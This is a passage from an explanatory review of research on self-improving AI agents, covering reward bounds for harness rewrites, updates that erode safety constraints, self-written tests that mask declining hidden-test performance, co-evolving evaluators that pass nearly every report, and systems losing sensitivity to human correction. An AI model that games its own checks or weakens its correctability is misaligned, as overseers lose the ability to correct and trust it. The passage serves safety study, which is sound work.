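A rewrite that fixes the agent's failures may also damage abilities it already had. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out how large the gain has to be. (A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a fixed language model.) Let *Z* be the agent's present failure rate, and let *L* be the change in its overall average reward that comes from tasks it now fails. Let δ now be a limit on how much its reward changes, on average, on tasks where it now succeeds. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The overall change is then at least

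*L* − (1 − *Z*) · δ

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and δ is 0.05. The second term is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the rewrite is certain to be an improvement if *L* is more than 0.03. Testers can only estimate these quantities. If each estimate may be wrong by 0.02, they have to assume the worst case and require an estimated *L* of more than 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.07, or about 0.063, which is about twice the threshold for exact values.

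If the total chance that any estimate is worse than assumed is limited, the guaranteed gains from successive rewrites add up. The steps need not be independent, as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. The results assume that the reward and the mix of user tasks stay fixed, and the testers need new comparison data after each accepted rewrite.

Cai and colleagues also found a ceiling. Their rule cannot confirm any further improvement once the agent's average reward reaches

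1 − (1 − *Z*) · δ − ε

where ε combines the errors of estimation. For an agent that fails 10% of its tasks, with δ at 0.05 and ε at 0.06, the ceiling is 0.895. An agent that earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure already has 0.9, so the rule would reject every rewrite. A second rule, which measures each candidate's own losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss, can go further.

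Because δ limits only an average, it can miss serious safety failures. If δ is 0.05, a successor can fail completely on 5% of the tasks its predecessor always did well and stay within the limit. Those tasks could include every case where the agent should refuse a dangerous request. Designers who care about such cases would need a separate test for them, with its own share of the risk.

### Do constraints survive successive updates?

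Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, surveyed the evidence on whether a system keeps to its behavioural constraints as it changes. They found repeated cases in which an apparently harmless update weakened them:

| Change | Length of experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama-2-7B further on harmless data | one pass through the data | obeyed more harmful requests, in a test with 330 prompts |
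| Letting a web agent remember tasks it had carried out | 106 steps | more inclined to unsafe actions |
| Letting the same agent remember its refusals | 106 steps | fewer unsafe actions, but more needless refusals |
| Retraining a news-writing model on generated text | 3 updates | political bias grew more than with real text |
| Retraining a face classifier on model-generated data | 10 generations | accuracy differed more between groups of people |

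The web agent's memories were enough to alter its behaviour in these experiments, even though its language model did not change. A verifier that compared only the weights of predecessor and successor would have found no difference.

Another study compared personal assistants that adapted to their users with assistants that did not. Adaptations that were useful at the time led to safety and privacy failures on later tasks. The researchers were searching for failures, so the study does not show how common they would be in ordinary use. Pu and colleagues also report that a security fault in one version can pass to its descendants and remain after further improvement on clean tasks.

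Letting the system write its own tests makes such losses harder to see. In one experiment, the system kept doing well on its own tests while its results on hidden tests got worse. In another, researchers let the evaluator change along with the agent and removed the evaluator's fixed reference points. One of the evaluator's measures then passed almost every report. Outside tests also miss many changes. A project's existing tests caught 25.3% of the revisions that changed a coding agent's behaviour. A specially designed set caught 59.9%, with false alarms on 4.0% of harmless revisions.

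One method considers only new versions of a model that still help with harmless requests and follow instructions, then picks the safest of these. It made four models safer over one to three rounds.

These experiments are short compared with the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined. The studies that Pu and colleagues compare for improvements in ability include one with 15 self-edits and another with 100 rounds of search. Pu and colleagues also examined six systems, among them the Darwin Gödel Machine, that use a revised improvement procedure to make later changes. The evidence that these systems' abilities improved is much stronger than the evidence that constraints and human control both survived. Pu and colleagues propose that a run should pass only if every required constraint holds at every scheduled check. For example, a run fails if an intermediate version discloses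 private data, even if the first and last versions behave perfectly.

### When a better score makes correction harder

A successor may pass every test of its present behaviour and still have lost some of its ability to learn from people's corrections. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls the underlying conflict the utility-learning tension. A system chooses changes that raise its utility on the evidence it has, but these changes may destroy the conditions it needs to learn reliably from a limited number of examples.

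Their example is a system that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens its fit to the data, so the system may keep raising it. A polynomial of degree 10 can match any pattern of answers on eleven numbers. If the degree reaches 10 and people then correct the system's answers for ten numbers, the system can obey every correction and still give either answer for any eleventh number.

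The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points for which the family can match every pattern of answers, and here it is 11. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. They prove that a fixed number of examples can guarantee accurate learning, whatever the source of the examples, if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version is not enough if the limit can rise without bound.

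They propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate data by a set margin and keeps the system within a fixed collection of rules. If every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least 2 percentage points, a system that starts at 30% and cannot get below 10% will accept at most ten changes. These conditions have the same weakness as the proof gate, in that relaxing them might raise the system's utility, so the system must not be able to relax them.

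Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) later apply the idea to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a system teachable if it can still absorb corrections and new goals after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. This differs from being willing to accept correction. If each correction closes half the remaining gap between what a system does and what people want, ten corrections close 99.9% of the gap. If the system first halves its sensitivity to corrections in each of ten rewrites, ten corrections close only 0.5% of it. The system has not refused any correction, and its scores on other tasks may be as good as before.

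The experimental evidence for this is still slight. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data, once stopping early and once continuing. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same corrections, and accuracy on similar held-out cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the one stopped early and 0.44 for the other. Results within each group varied by more than 0.3 points, so the difference is small compared with the spread. The classifiers also did not rewrite themselves.

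Designers can test the proposed remedy without first establishing how common the problem is. They could give every successor the same set of corrections, measure how much it improves on related cases, and reject it if the improvement is too small. Each successor would then need more tests, and would perform somewhat worse because it has to keep part of its capacity free for later correction. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's also gives some protection, because people can return to a version that still learns from their corrections, provided they notice that this ability has been lost while they still control which version runs.
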